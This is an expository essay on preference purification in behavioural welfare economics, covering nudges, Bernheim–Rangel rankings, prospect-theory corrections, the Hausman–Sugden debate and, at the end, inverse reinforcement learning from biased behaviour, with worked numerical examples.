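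Thaler and Sunstein do not want the cafeteria director to impose her own tastes. A nudge is supposed to make people better off "as judged by themselves", but their actual choices are a fallible guide to that judgment. In the test that Infante and colleagues quote from *Nudge*, a decision is bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This is close to Harsanyi's definition of a true preference, though he did not specifically mention self-control.

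To apply the test, a planner identifies which of the four conditions failed, works out what the person would have chosen if it had held, and makes that option easier to choose. Choosing a prescription drug plan, one of Sunstein and Thaler's own topics, suits this procedure. Suppose a man takes three medicines every month. Plan A costs $40 a month plus $10 for each medicine, and plan B costs $25 a month plus $25 for each. He picks plan B because the basic charge is lower, and pays $100 a month instead of $70. If the plans are otherwise alike, he would have chosen plan A had he added up the costs, so a website that displays the total helps him by his own standards.

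The test is less decisive about the snacks. People who ordered fruit and then took chocolate may have lacked self-control, which would make the fruit their true preference. But a lack of self-control cannot explain why people ordered more chocolate in the late afternoon, since they were ordering snacks to eat a week later. If the fault was inattention, it is unclear who was inattentive. People who had just eaten may have neglected their future hunger, and hungry people may have neglected everything except hunger. People with full attention would give each consideration its proper weight, but the test does not specify what that weight is.

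The test gives no result for Clara. She can see the mug, knows the prices, can compare them, and needs no willpower to do so. A planner could assume that a perfectly attentive Clara would name the same price whether she was selling or choosing. Sunstein and Thaler's argument needs some such assumption, because the cafeteria director could not use customers' corrected preferences to decide where to put the cake if those preferences also depended on where it stood. But even if Clara would name one price, the four conditions do not determine what it would be.

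### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by what a person actually chooses and leave them unranked where her choices conflict. They avoid the question of what people would choose under ideal conditions.

They describe a choice situation as a pair (S, d). S is the set of available options and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. Examples are the time at which she chooses, the order of a list, or a label that marks one option as the default. Let C(S, d) be the options she is willing to choose in that situation. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if

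y is not in C(S, d) for any situation (S, d) in which x and y are both available.

In other words, she never chooses y when x is available. The definition covers only the situations the planner accepts as evidence, and he may exclude any he considers suspect.

Clara's two situations offer the same options and differ only in the ancillary condition, which is whether she starts out with the mug.

| Amount of money offered | As a seller | As a chooser | Ranking |
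|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $3.12 | Keeps the mug | Takes the mug | Mug above money |
| Between $3.12 and $7.12 | Keeps the mug | Takes the money | None |
| More than $7.12 | Takes the money | Takes the money | Money above mug |

A planner can therefore say that Clara is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $9 than with the mug, but he can't say whether the mug or $5 is better for her. The range of amounts he can't rank against the mug is $4.00 wide, which is more than the mug is worth to her as a chooser.

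Leaving two options unranked is different from calling them equally good. Both $4 and $6 are unranked against the mug, but Clara would always take $6 over $4. A planner who treated "unranked" as "equal" would have to conclude that $4 and $6 are each as good as the mug, and so as good as each other.

The ranking P* is never circular, even if the person's choices are. Suppose someone chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}, so that her choices are circular like Jack's preferences. If P* ranked a above b, b above c and c above a, she could choose nothing from {a, b, c}, because each option would be ruled out by another. But she has to choose something. If she chooses a, then she has chosen a over c on one occasion and c over a on another, so P* leaves those two unranked and still ranks a above b and b above c.

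Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs of options as possible without ever placing an available alternative above what a person chose in an accepted situation. A planner who accepts all of Clara's choices therefore cannot claim that a nudge would have improved on any of them. He has to discard some choices before he can reach Sunstein and Thaler's conclusions.

He also has to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red if somebody else picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The fact that the person chose the car herself would no longer hold, so it is an ancillary condition. They count hunger at the time of eating as relevant to welfare, which fits the defence of the difference between the snack table's rows. They treat the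 time of choosing as ancillary, so if someone prefers one snack in advance but the other on the day, neither ranks above the other.

Prior ownership of the mug is harder to classify. If Clara would enjoy a mug more because it was already hers, keeping her own mug and receiving a new one are different outcomes, and her two prices do not conflict. Economists using the framework can disagree about such cases, but they must state what they disagree about.

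### Which choices to discard

Bernheim and Rangel propose to discard a choice if the person was wrong about her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or mispredicted what would follow from her choice. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. A planner may ignore such a visitor's "choice" to step in front of a car and consult the choices he makes when watching the traffic. On this account, a mistake is a choice in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices in situations that are not suspect.

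Evidence other than choices can show that a situation is suspect. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, his choice of x is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel would also accept evidence from brain scans. They had earlier argued that cues associated with a drug disrupt an addict's ability to forecast rewards, so they would disregard the choices he makes when those cues are present and look at choices he makes elsewhere, such as committing himself in advance.

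Discarding one of Clara's choices would close the gap completely. Her price is $3.12 without the selling situation and $7.12 without the choosing situation. But she knew what she could have in both situations, so by this standard neither choice is suspect. More evidence about the experiments might change that. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, deny that people's reluctance to trade in such experiments is evidence of an endowment effect. If sellers asked for $7.12 only because they misunderstood the procedure, a planner could discard their answers, but he would need evidence of the misunderstanding beyond the high price itself.

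He might ask Clara which of her two choices was right. Bernheim and Rangel reply that her answer is only another choice, and that choices alone cannot justify giving it priority over the others. They also doubt that he should follow whichever choice is more common. Most people buy mugs more often than they sell them, which would favour the lower price. But there is no obvious way to count situations, and a person may think most clearly in an unusual one.

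If the planner has no good reason to discard any of Clara's choices, the result is a range of values for her mug. A university that wants to take the mug back and be sure of leaving her no worse off has to pay her $7.12. This approach can't determine whether $5 would be enough. That is a drawback for policymakers who need a single figure, but an economist who reports one has made a judgment that Clara's choices do not support.

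### Correcting a survey answer

Health economists often need a single figure for the value of a state of health. One way to get it is the standard gamble, in which a person considers a treatment that could cure or kill her and names the chance of a cure that would make her indifferent between taking it and staying in that state. Researchers can also start with a gamble between full health and death, with the odds fixed, and ask which state of health would be just as good if it were certain. If people maximized expected utility, the two methods would give the same figure. They usually don't, because people seem more averse to risk when they name a probability than when they name a state of health.

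Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, propose to correct the answers with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also act as if the probabilities differed from the stated ones. As Sugden explains the correction, the analyst first fits a version of prospect theory to people's choices. This yields a utility for each state of health, a number for loss aversion, and two numbers for the distortion of probabilities, one for gains and one for losses. The analyst then keeps the utilities and sets the other three numbers to 1, which turns the model into expected utility theory.

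Suppose Tom is indifferent between a state of health x for certain and a gamble with a 0.90 chance of full health and a 0.10 chance of death. Give death a utility of 0, full health a utility of 1 and x an unknown utility U. By expected utility theory, U = 0.90.

According to prospect theory, Tom is likely to take x as his reference point, because the question offers it to him for certain. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U. Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the weights he gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and let λ be the number of times more heavily he counts a loss than a gain. If he is indifferent when the chance of full health is p, then

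w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U,

and solving for U gives

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)).

In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with typical values of 0.61 for γ in the case of gains, 0.69 in the case of losses, and 2.25 for λ. These give w⁺(0.90) = 0.712 and w⁻(0.10) = 0.170. A 90 per cent chance of full health therefore counts as if it were only 71 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of death as if it were 17 per cent. The corrected utility is

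U = 0.712 / (0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170) ≈ 0.65.

Each part of the correction lowers the figure by about a tenth on its own.

| Correction | Utility of x |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.80 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.65 |

The correction would matter to a health service, because it raises the value of curing Tom of x for ten years from 10 × (1 − 0.90) = 1 quality-adjusted life year to 3.5. The value rises because the analyst now attributes much of Tom's reluctance to gamble to his dislike of losses and his treatment of probabilities, and less of it to how good life in x is.

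The fall from 0.90 to 0.65 depends on all of the following assumptions:

- Tom chose in the way that this version of prospect theory describes, including the shape of the weighting function.
- He took x as his reference point. If he had started from death, x and full health would both have been gains, loss aversion would have played no part, and U would be w⁺(0.90), or about 0.71.
- His loss aversion and probability weighting match the typical values, although Tversky and Kahneman estimated these from gambles for money. With a λ of 1.5 the corrected utility would be 0.74, and with a λ of 3 it would be 0.58.
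- The utility of a state of health does not itself depend on the reference point, so it stays the same when the analyst removes loss aversion.
- Loss aversion is only an effect of how the researchers framed the question. Tom does not care, on reflection, about keeping what he already has.
- His weighting of probabilities is a distortion, and not a considered attitude to risk.
- Expected utility is the right standard for the corrected figure, which people who stand by the usual answers to the Allais gambles would dispute.

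Evidence about Tom's choices can bear on the first three assumptions. For example, fitting the model to his own answers would remove the need for typical values. The last three are judgments about which influences on his answer ought to count, so data about his choices can't settle them.

The correction can make the two survey methods agree. Suppose a researcher now asks Tom which state of health, for certain, would be as good as a 0.90 chance of full health. He sees every outcome as a gain this time, so he names a state y with a utility of w⁺(0.90), or about 0.71. Without correction, both x and y would get a utility of 0.90, even though he prefers y. The corrected figures of 0.65 and 0.71 rank them correctly. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, their corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods. That is good evidence that the model describes how people answer such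 questions, but it does not show that people would want an adviser to ignore their loss aversion.

Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather interview people and ask them to reconsider inconsistent answers. They recommend using the corrected figures only where that is impossible, as when a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's answers to an old survey. They attribute the biases to imperfect methods of measurement rather than to irrationality in the person. Sunstein and Thaler wanted to help people who choose badly for themselves, whereas this correction helps someone who has to choose on another person's behalf.

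### Hausman's qualified endorsement

None of these methods explains how a preference could be mistaken. If a preference were just a taste, like a liking for lentil soup, there would be nothing to correct. Hausman offered an explanation in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. In the definition that Infante and colleagues quote, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks is relevant to how much she values them.

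Hausman calls a preference in this sense a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option against another, and subjective because it depends on what Jill values. It is total because it covers everything she thinks relevant, such as price, pleasure, health and her promises to other people. Preferences are therefore more like judgments than feelings, and Jill can get them wrong, for example by overlooking something she would consider important.

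Hausman denies that satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests, and sometimes they are wrong about what will benefit them. But they usually care about their own welfare and know a good deal about it, so their preferences are often good evidence of what would benefit them. Their preferences are worse evidence when their reasoning is faulty. His list of faults includes overconfidence, inattention, short-sightedness, conformity, addiction and a bias towards the status quo.

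He applies this to cost-benefit analysis, which calculates a policy's net benefit as what the gainers would pay for it minus the compensation the losers would require. The mug experiment shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a dean considers taking a mug from one student and giving it to another. By the median figures, the recipient would pay $2.87 and the owner would want $7.12, so the net benefit is −$4.25. If the dean had already moved the mug, moving it back would also have a net benefit of −$4.25. The analysis would favour whichever distribution was already in place, much as the labourer's adapted preferences favoured whatever policy was in force.

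Hausman advises against relying on net benefits when such flaws distort people's preferences. In these cases he supports purification as a way of measuring welfare, but has serious reservations about nudging people to choose accordingly. An economist who accepts his view could correct the estimate of what a mug is worth to Clara without thinking that anyone should steer her towards selling it.

The economist would still need to find the corrected figure, which on Hausman's definition means asking what Clara would say after considering everything she thinks relevant. She might decide that it matters that the mug was already hers, in which case she can keep both of her prices, or that it doesn't, and settle on a single price, perhaps $5. She might also have no settled view of what a mug is worth, in which case there is no corrected figure to find. Infante and colleagues think economists overlook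 this last possibility because they picture an inner rational agent who already knows the answer.

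## Objections to purification and the replies

If Clara has no settled view of what a mug is worth, an economist who reports a corrected price of $5 has invented a preference and attributed it to her. In 2016, Infante and colleagues raised this objection against preference purification in general, and philosophers were still arguing about it ten years later.

The critics accept that people sometimes choose badly, as when a household overpays for identical electricity. But that case is special because the tariffs can be ranked by final price, whatever anyone thinks, and there is no similar way to rank a cake and an apple.

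The case for nudging depends on whether a choice is a mistake. Infante and colleagues describe a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate because she knows better. The child has made no mistake, since chocolate really is pleasant and the child cannot yet understand the reasons against eating it. Sunstein and Thaler do not want planners to treat adults this way, so they need to show that a customer who chooses cake has made a mistake by his own standards.

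### The inner rational agent

The argument of Infante and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. Purifiers want to make people better off by their own judgment. A true preference must therefore be a judgment of the person's own, and not a fact about her health or wealth.
2. True preferences must not depend on context. If Clara's corrected price still depended on whether she was selling or choosing, it would be no better a guide than the two prices she actually gave.
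3. Since these judgments don't simply record facts about the world, such facts can't explain why they are consistent. The person must be capable of some kind of reasoning that would make them consistent if nothing interfered.
4. Psychologists have found many influences on choice but no such reasoning. Purifiers do not describe it either, and only list the faults it is free from, such as inattention and weak will.
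5. Purifiers therefore assume, without evidence, that each person contains a rational agent, and that the rest of her psychology is a shell that distorts the agent's decisions.

The conclusion sounds like a caricature, since no economist believes in a little person inside the head. In *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain that "inner rational agent" is only their name for the capacity in step 3. Purifiers need not believe in anything more than that capacity, but they do proceed as if people had it.

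Step 4 is the main psychological claim. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Joe, a cafeteria customer, scores cake 8 for pleasure and 2 for health, and fruit 3 for pleasure and 8 for health. The food at the front of the counter affects how much attention he gives to pleasure and to health.

| Display | Weight on pleasure | Weight on health | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the front | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
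| Fruit at the front | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The table predicts that Joe will take the cake under one display and the fruit under the other. Calling one pair of weights correct would not improve the prediction. Some economists still treat one set of weights as correct. In a 2013 model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, for example, consumers give extra weight to whatever stands out, and the weights they would use if nothing stood out represent their true values.

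Infante and colleagues doubt that purifiers can find the missing reasoning in the popular theory that the mind has a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2. System 2 evolved later and seems to help when System 1 gets into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason why it should be able to make every decision by itself. Kahneman, who made the distinction famous, argued in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

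It is also hard to say what error the prospect-theory correction removes. With the typical figures used for Tom's survey answer, falling from certainty to a 99 per cent chance lowers the decision weight by 0.088, while falling from an 11 to a 10 per cent chance lowers it by only 0.009. This difference can explain the usual answers to Allais's gambles. Someone who insists on the certain $500,000 acts as if the other gamble's 1 per cent chance of winning nothing were nearly 9 per cent. But he would say the chance is 1 per cent, because the organizer has just told him, so he has no false belief to correct. Infante and colleagues conclude that expected utility theory roughly describes the choices people make, but not the reasoning that leads to them.

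### A flawless reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who meets all four conditions of Sunstein and Thaler's test. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's willpower and a computer's memory containing every published fact, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front, and would pay a little extra for it. If SuperReasoner does the same, the cafeteria director cannot use the test to find out what Joe truly prefers.

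The game theorist Michael Bacharach's work on framing suggests one reason why the cake's position might affect Joe's choice. To Joe, "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" may be different options, and decision theory has no rule for deciding when two options are the same. Hausman would reject this redescription because the cake's position is no reason to value it more.

Infante and colleagues have another argument that grants Hausman this point. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this knowledge may not settle how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. In that case, he judges neither option better and does not judge them equal. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the display. His willpower would help him resist if he thought the other option was better, but he doesn't.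 He breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, so even a flawless reasoner's choice can depend on the display.

A purifier could answer that a fully rational person must rank all his options, so SuperReasoner has to make up his mind. Infante and colleagues doubt this, and think it would not help even if it were true. If SuperReasoner chose arbitrarily, for instance by tossing an imaginary coin, the director could not find out from Joe how the coin would have landed, and she would have no reason to call the result Joe's preference.

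Joe's willingness to pay extra for whichever dish is at the front can lose him money, which might suggest that something has gone wrong. Suppose he pays 20 cents to exchange his fruit for the cake at the front. The server then swaps the two dishes, and Joe pays another 20 cents to get the fruit back. He now has the fruit he started with and 40 cents less. SuperReasoner can avoid this loss by refusing the second exchange, without ranking cake and fruit. Infante and colleagues make the same point with a person who never exchanges anything. Nobody can exploit her in this way, although no single ranking explains her choices.

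The example shows that sound reasoning can leave a choice open, but it doesn't show how often this happens. If the cake would put Joe in hospital, SuperReasoner would take the fruit wherever it was. Purifiers could therefore keep their method for choices where one option is clearly better by the person's own standards, but they would need a way to recognize those choices.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied to the critics in the same year. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, finds three complaints in their paper: purified preferences have no basis in psychology, there is little evidence about them, and policies should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. He questions all three. ("Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's word for an imaginary person who always thinks and chooses well.)

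Hausman denies that he needs to assume an inner agent in order to say what Joe would prefer. In his example, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and infers that Joe would prefer the fruit if he were free of error. The evidence is about the actual Joe, who can dispute the conclusion.

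Infante and colleagues respond by describing Joe more fully. He also thinks small pleasures matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions but believes life should leave some room for spontaneity. When he notices his waistline in the mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. To treat only the choice of cake as a mistake, Hausman must assume that Joe judges correctly at the mirror but not in the cafeteria.

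This is a good reply for a man who sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes the fruit. But someone else may regret the cake that evening, the next morning, and even while queuing for another slice. Harsanyi would have had little trouble identifying her true preference, and we don't need to assume an inner agent to see that she would rather stop. Regret can therefore be useful evidence if researchers ask about it in more than one situation and also ask whether people regret the fruit.

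An advocate of behavioural welfare economics suggested privately to Infante and colleagues that Joe himself could choose the situation that best represented his true self. They answer that his idea of his true self may depend on where he is when someone asks him. At the mirror he may identify with the Joe who keeps his resolutions, and in the cafeteria with the Joe who enjoys himself. Bernheim and Rangel had raised much the same objection to asking Clara which of her choices was right.

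Hausman also proposed experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that it is often unclear which way of asking is unbiased. Suppose a woman chooses an 80 per cent chance of £10 over a 10 per cent chance of £80, but then says that the first gamble is worth £7 to her and the second £9. Experimenters have often found such reversals. Choosing and pricing both seem fair ways of asking what someone prefers.

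### Consistency without a mental process

In 2023, the philosopher Lukas Beck defined a person's purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met every requirement of consistency but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual ones. This definition does not mention reasoning. Beck distinguishes reasoning well from having attitudes that fit together. A person's attitudes may fit together because she thought carefully, because a friend pointed out a conflict, or by luck.

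Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires taking fruit instead of cake, and knows that the choice is up to him, but still intends to take the cake. If we replace that intention with one to take the fruit, his attitudes become consistent. According to Beck's definition, his purified preference is then for fruit, even if no mental process would have led him to it.

Beck thus avoids step 3 of the argument against purification. But Joe, like Peter with his mouse droppings, could also become consistent by no longer caring about his health, and his purified preference would then be for cake. Beck accepts that several consistent versions of a person may be equally close to the actual one. He would choose between them using other evidence about welfare, such as the common observation that health is usually good for people. He thinks this observation can break a tie between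 two versions of Joe, but he does not think it outweighs a consistent, well-informed person's preference for cake.

This solution requires Hausman's view that preferences are evidence about a person's welfare. If welfare consisted in satisfying her preferences, there would be no other evidence to break the tie. The solution also requires that relevant evidence exist. If Clara were consistent, she might value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, and common observations about what makes lives go well do not favour either price.

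Beck also has to explain why the preferences of an imaginary, consistent Joe should matter to the real, inconsistent one. He proposes that if these preferences are good evidence of what benefits the consistent Joe, they are also good evidence of what benefits the real Joe. A critic might object that the real Joe, given an apple, would immediately swap it for a chocolate bar. Beck replies that the apple may still be better for him, although a friend might do more good by persuading him to eat fruit than by giving him an apple.

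### Finding out why context matters

In *Permissible preference purification*, Abrahamson (2024) considers what economists should do if true preferences sometimes depend on context. He thinks they can still use true preferences to judge welfare, but they have to establish the source of each context-dependent choice. The source determines whether they may correct the choice, and sometimes it supports a definite judgment about the person's welfare.

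Suppose three cafeteria customers all take whatever is at the front of the counter. Dina doesn't notice the dishes at the back, and would always take fruit if she did. Omar sees everything but can't decide between cake and fruit, so he takes the nearer one. Ruth believes that the staff put cake at the front when they are celebrating something, and she likes to join in. The cafeteria director has good reason to correct for Dina's oversight. But Omar has made no mistake, and Ruth has a reason to choose differently when the display changes, provided she is right about what it means.

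The director can't distinguish the three customers by their purchases, but she could find out more by putting up a sign that lists every dish. If Dina then takes fruit under both displays, the display affected her earlier only because she overlooked the fruit. The sign would make no difference to Omar. This investigation is more demanding than Sunstein and Thaler's approach, because the same display may produce mistakes in some customers and reasonable choices in others.

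Even when we know the source, we may not know which choice to correct. With the snack orders, for example, either the hungry people or those who had just eaten could have chosen badly because they found it hard to imagine a different appetite. So economists who follow Abrahamson still need a standard for deciding which influences are faults and what the person would have chosen without them.

### Being precise in more than one way

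In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) shows that the problem of ties is more general. She grants that rational people have preferences that are complete, transitive and consistent with expected utility theory. She also thinks that purifiers do not need an inner agent if they look for the preferences people ought to have, given their desires and commitments. But she argues that even if people ought to have precise preferences, it does not follow that economists can measure their welfare precisely.

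Consider someone who is choosing among three of Thoma's flats at the same rent.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever of two flats is better in more respects, she will prefer D to C for its size and commute, E to D for its size and its distance from nature, and C to E for its commute and its distance from nature. Her preferences run in a circle. She can make them consistent by reversing any one of the three:

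- Reversing her preference for D over C gives the ranking C, E, D.
- Reversing her preference for E over D gives the ranking D, C, E.
- Reversing her preference for C over E gives the ranking E, D, C.

Each of these rankings is transitive and has a different flat at the top. Transitivity requires her to give up the circle, but not to break it at any particular point. Her desires might determine where to break it, but they may not if she has never decided how much a shorter commute is worth in square metres. Thoma calls people like this fuzzy, because their attitudes are vague or leave such comparisons open.

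She need not be indifferent between C and D either. A slight improvement to one option may not make it preferable, as with the mug and the sums of money that a planner could not rank against it. Her desires don't determine exactly how large a flat in D's building must be for her to prefer it to C.

Vague desires cause a similar problem. Suppose she wants tasteful fittings and is looking at a long row of flats, identical except that each has slightly less ornate fittings than the one before. She finds the first flat tacky and the last one tasteful, but replacing one golden door handle never seems to turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one. She is indifferent between any two neighbouring flats but prefers the last to the first, which violates transitivity. To be consistent, she has to draw a line somewhere in the row, but neither her desire for good taste nor the theory determines where. Thoma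 thinks that attitudes to risk are often unsettled too, so there may be no fact about which of two inconsistent answers to Allais's gambles better reflects what someone wants.

The future tenant can become more precise in two ways. She can refine her desires, for example by deciding how many minutes of travel an extra room is worth, and her interests will then be precise too. Or she can leave her desires as they are and arbitrarily pick a ranking to guide her choices. Thoma thinks her welfare might then remain indeterminate.

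An economist who assigns the tenant a single ranking before she has done either claims more than is true of her. Thoma worries that planners will then intervene needlessly. If the tenant chooses one flat today and another tomorrow, and loses nothing by changing her mind, she has not acted against her interests on either day. Planners may also use their own values to decide what people have left undecided. According to Thoma, Thaler and Sunstein tend to assume that customers really want the healthier food, and analysts who correct survey answers with prospect theory impose risk neutrality. Thoma objects to presenting the planner's judgment as the customer's own, not to valuing health.

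Thoma's argument applies only to people whose desires don't settle which option they should choose. A man who wants the cheapest prescription drug plan but adds up the charges wrongly has a precise aim, so correcting his choice involves no fallacy. We would need empirical evidence, beyond her examples, to know how many inconsistent choices resemble his and how many resemble the tenant's.

### Regularising, adding options or leaving gaps

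Infante and colleagues think policymakers can keep correcting inconsistent data if they describe this as "regularising" the data, which means altering them to fit a model without claiming to find anything hidden in people's minds. For example, an economist who maps unemployment may need one address for each job seeker, although some have two homes and others have none. She adopts a rule for these cases, and nobody supposes that it reveals where a person with two homes truly lives.

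Sugden reads the prospect-theory correction similarly. A health service has to compare treatments consistently, so it may adjust Tom's answers without claiming that he made a mistake. On this reading, the policymakers take responsibility for the standard of consistency they impose. They could not use expected utility theory to find Tom's true preference, because the theory permits many different rankings and gives no grounds for calling one more rational than another.

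Sugden doubts that people always have a true preference of this kind. Suppose you win a choice between €100 for certain and an even chance of €250 or nothing. You could think of both prizes as gains, or of the €100 as already yours and the gamble as a risk of losing it. The gamble may attract you more when you think of it the first way. Sugden compares this to the picture that people can see as either a vase or two faces, because neither way is the correct one.

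Regularisation gives the health service the single figure it needs without relying on a doubtful claim about Tom's psychology, but the figure is weaker evidence about his welfare. If another analyst used a different rule and got a different figure, the service could not tell which was right by studying Tom, and would have to defend its choice of rule on other grounds.

Sugden favours a more radical alternative, which judges policies by people's opportunities instead of their preferences. On his criterion, a person is better off with set B than with set A if B contains every option in A and at least one more. Its most attractive feature is that preferences adapted to a restriction cannot affect its results. The landowner makes the labourer better off by unlocking the gate, even if the labourer was content with it locked.

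However, the criterion does not settle many of the decisions planners face. It gives the cafeteria director no reason to put either dish at the front, since her customers have the same options under both displays. It also cannot rank a ramp, a swimming pool and a bus route if none of them gives people everything that another does. People who restrict their own options may doubt that an extra option is always an improvement. If Joe leaves most of his money at home so that he can't buy cake, he apparently prefers the smaller set of options, at least for that afternoon.

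These gaps matter less if welfare economists are not mainly advising a planner. Sugden wants to address citizens and recommend arrangements that each can see are in her own interest. A citizen may know that the way options are displayed affects her choices and still want public officials to respect what she chooses.

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with Sugden that economists should defer to people's own views about what is good for them, but thinks economists can still compare individual options while doing so. She distinguishes two meanings of "true preference". If true preferences are actual mental states, then people whose choices are inconsistent must be acting against their own better judgment, and it is implausible that everyone who gives the usual answers to Allais's gambles is doing that. If true preferences are hypothetical,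 they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who wants a map would have no use for it if fully informed.

To avoid both problems, Thoma bases welfare on a person's more fundamental desires and treats preferences as conclusions about which options serve them. A preference is mistaken if the person has reasoned badly from those desires. Economists can then use Bernheim and Rangel's ranking and accept that it leaves some options unranked relative to each other. They can still conclude that Clara is better off with the mug than with $2, which the opportunity criterion does not allow.

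Infante and colleagues find a ranking with such gaps rather unhelpful. But in her 2026 paper Thoma cites default pension contributions as a case where people's interests are clear enough for such a ranking to guide policy. Where people's interests aren't clear, she would also allow economists to fill the gaps with other values, such as health, if they do so openly and under democratic control. The economists would then no longer be measuring only what people want for themselves.

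### Evidence and values in the dispute

Some of these disagreements are about psychology, and better experiments could reduce them. Researchers could ask Joe to compare cake and fruit at the mirror, in the cafeteria, and again after he has discussed his conflicting answers. They could also test whether displays work mainly by making people overlook options, as in Dina's case, or by swaying people who can't decide, as in Omar's.

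Suppose that, after such a discussion, nine out of ten customers each gave the same ranking wherever the researchers asked them. Infante and colleagues would have to admit that most people can form a preference between cake and fruit that does not depend on context, and Thoma would have less reason to call these customers' preferences fuzzy. The finding would still not show that rationality requires a complete ranking of everything.

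It would not settle the disagreements about welfare either. Hausman could still treat the customers' rankings as fallible evidence of what is good for them, and Sugden could argue that public officials should provide both dishes and let people choose. If most customers never settled on a ranking, the director could still put the fruit at the front because it is healthier, but she could not claim to be following the customers' own judgment.

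## Learning an agent's goals from imperfect behaviour

Economists who correct people's choices usually have only a few answers from each person. Computer scientists have asked whether a program given a long enough record of someone's behaviour could infer what she wants, without anybody first deciding which of her choices were mistakes. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, the program is given the behaviour and has to infer the reward function behind it.

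Copying a driver's movements would be easier than learning her goals, but a program that only copies her can't drive better than she does and may fail on an unfamiliar road. If it learns that she wants to arrive quickly and safely, it can plan its own actions to achieve that.

To get from behaviour to rewards, the program needs some assumption about how well people pursue their goals. The usual one is that they make random errors, and make costly errors less often than cheap ones. If fruit has reward r_f and cake has reward r_c, the probability that Joe takes the fruit is

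e^(βr_f) / (e^(βr_f) + e^(βr_c)),

where β measures how reliably he picks the better option. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he approaches perfect rationality. Suppose β is 1 and Joe takes the cake on nine days out of ten. The program will conclude that cake is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to him than fruit. It treats the one day with fruit as the slip, and has no way to consider that the nine days with cake were the slips.

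### Donuts on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program that assumes her errors are random may predict her smoking very well and still get her values wrong. The paper proposed building systematic faults into the model, namely false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter divides the utility of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures her impatience.

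In the main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is 1, a donut is worth 10 to her and a meal at the café is worth 19.

| Where Alice is | Donut shop on her route | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 / (1 + 6) = 1.43 | 19 / (1 + 8) = 2.11 |
| One step from the donut shop | 10 / (1 + 1) = 5.00 | 19 / (1 + 3) = 4.75 |

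Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same utilities but foresees the change, so she takes a ten-step detour to the café that avoids the donut shop. At the start, the café is worth 19/11 = 1.73 to her by this route, more than the 10/6 = 1.67 she would get from another donut shop five steps away in a different direction.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that uses a walker's route to work out the probability of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error. They gave it three trips in which the same walker chose donuts twice and the café once. It put the probability that she preferred the café at 59 per cent, because a detour on one of the trips suggested that she was avoiding temptation. A version that left out impatience inferred that she preferred donuts.

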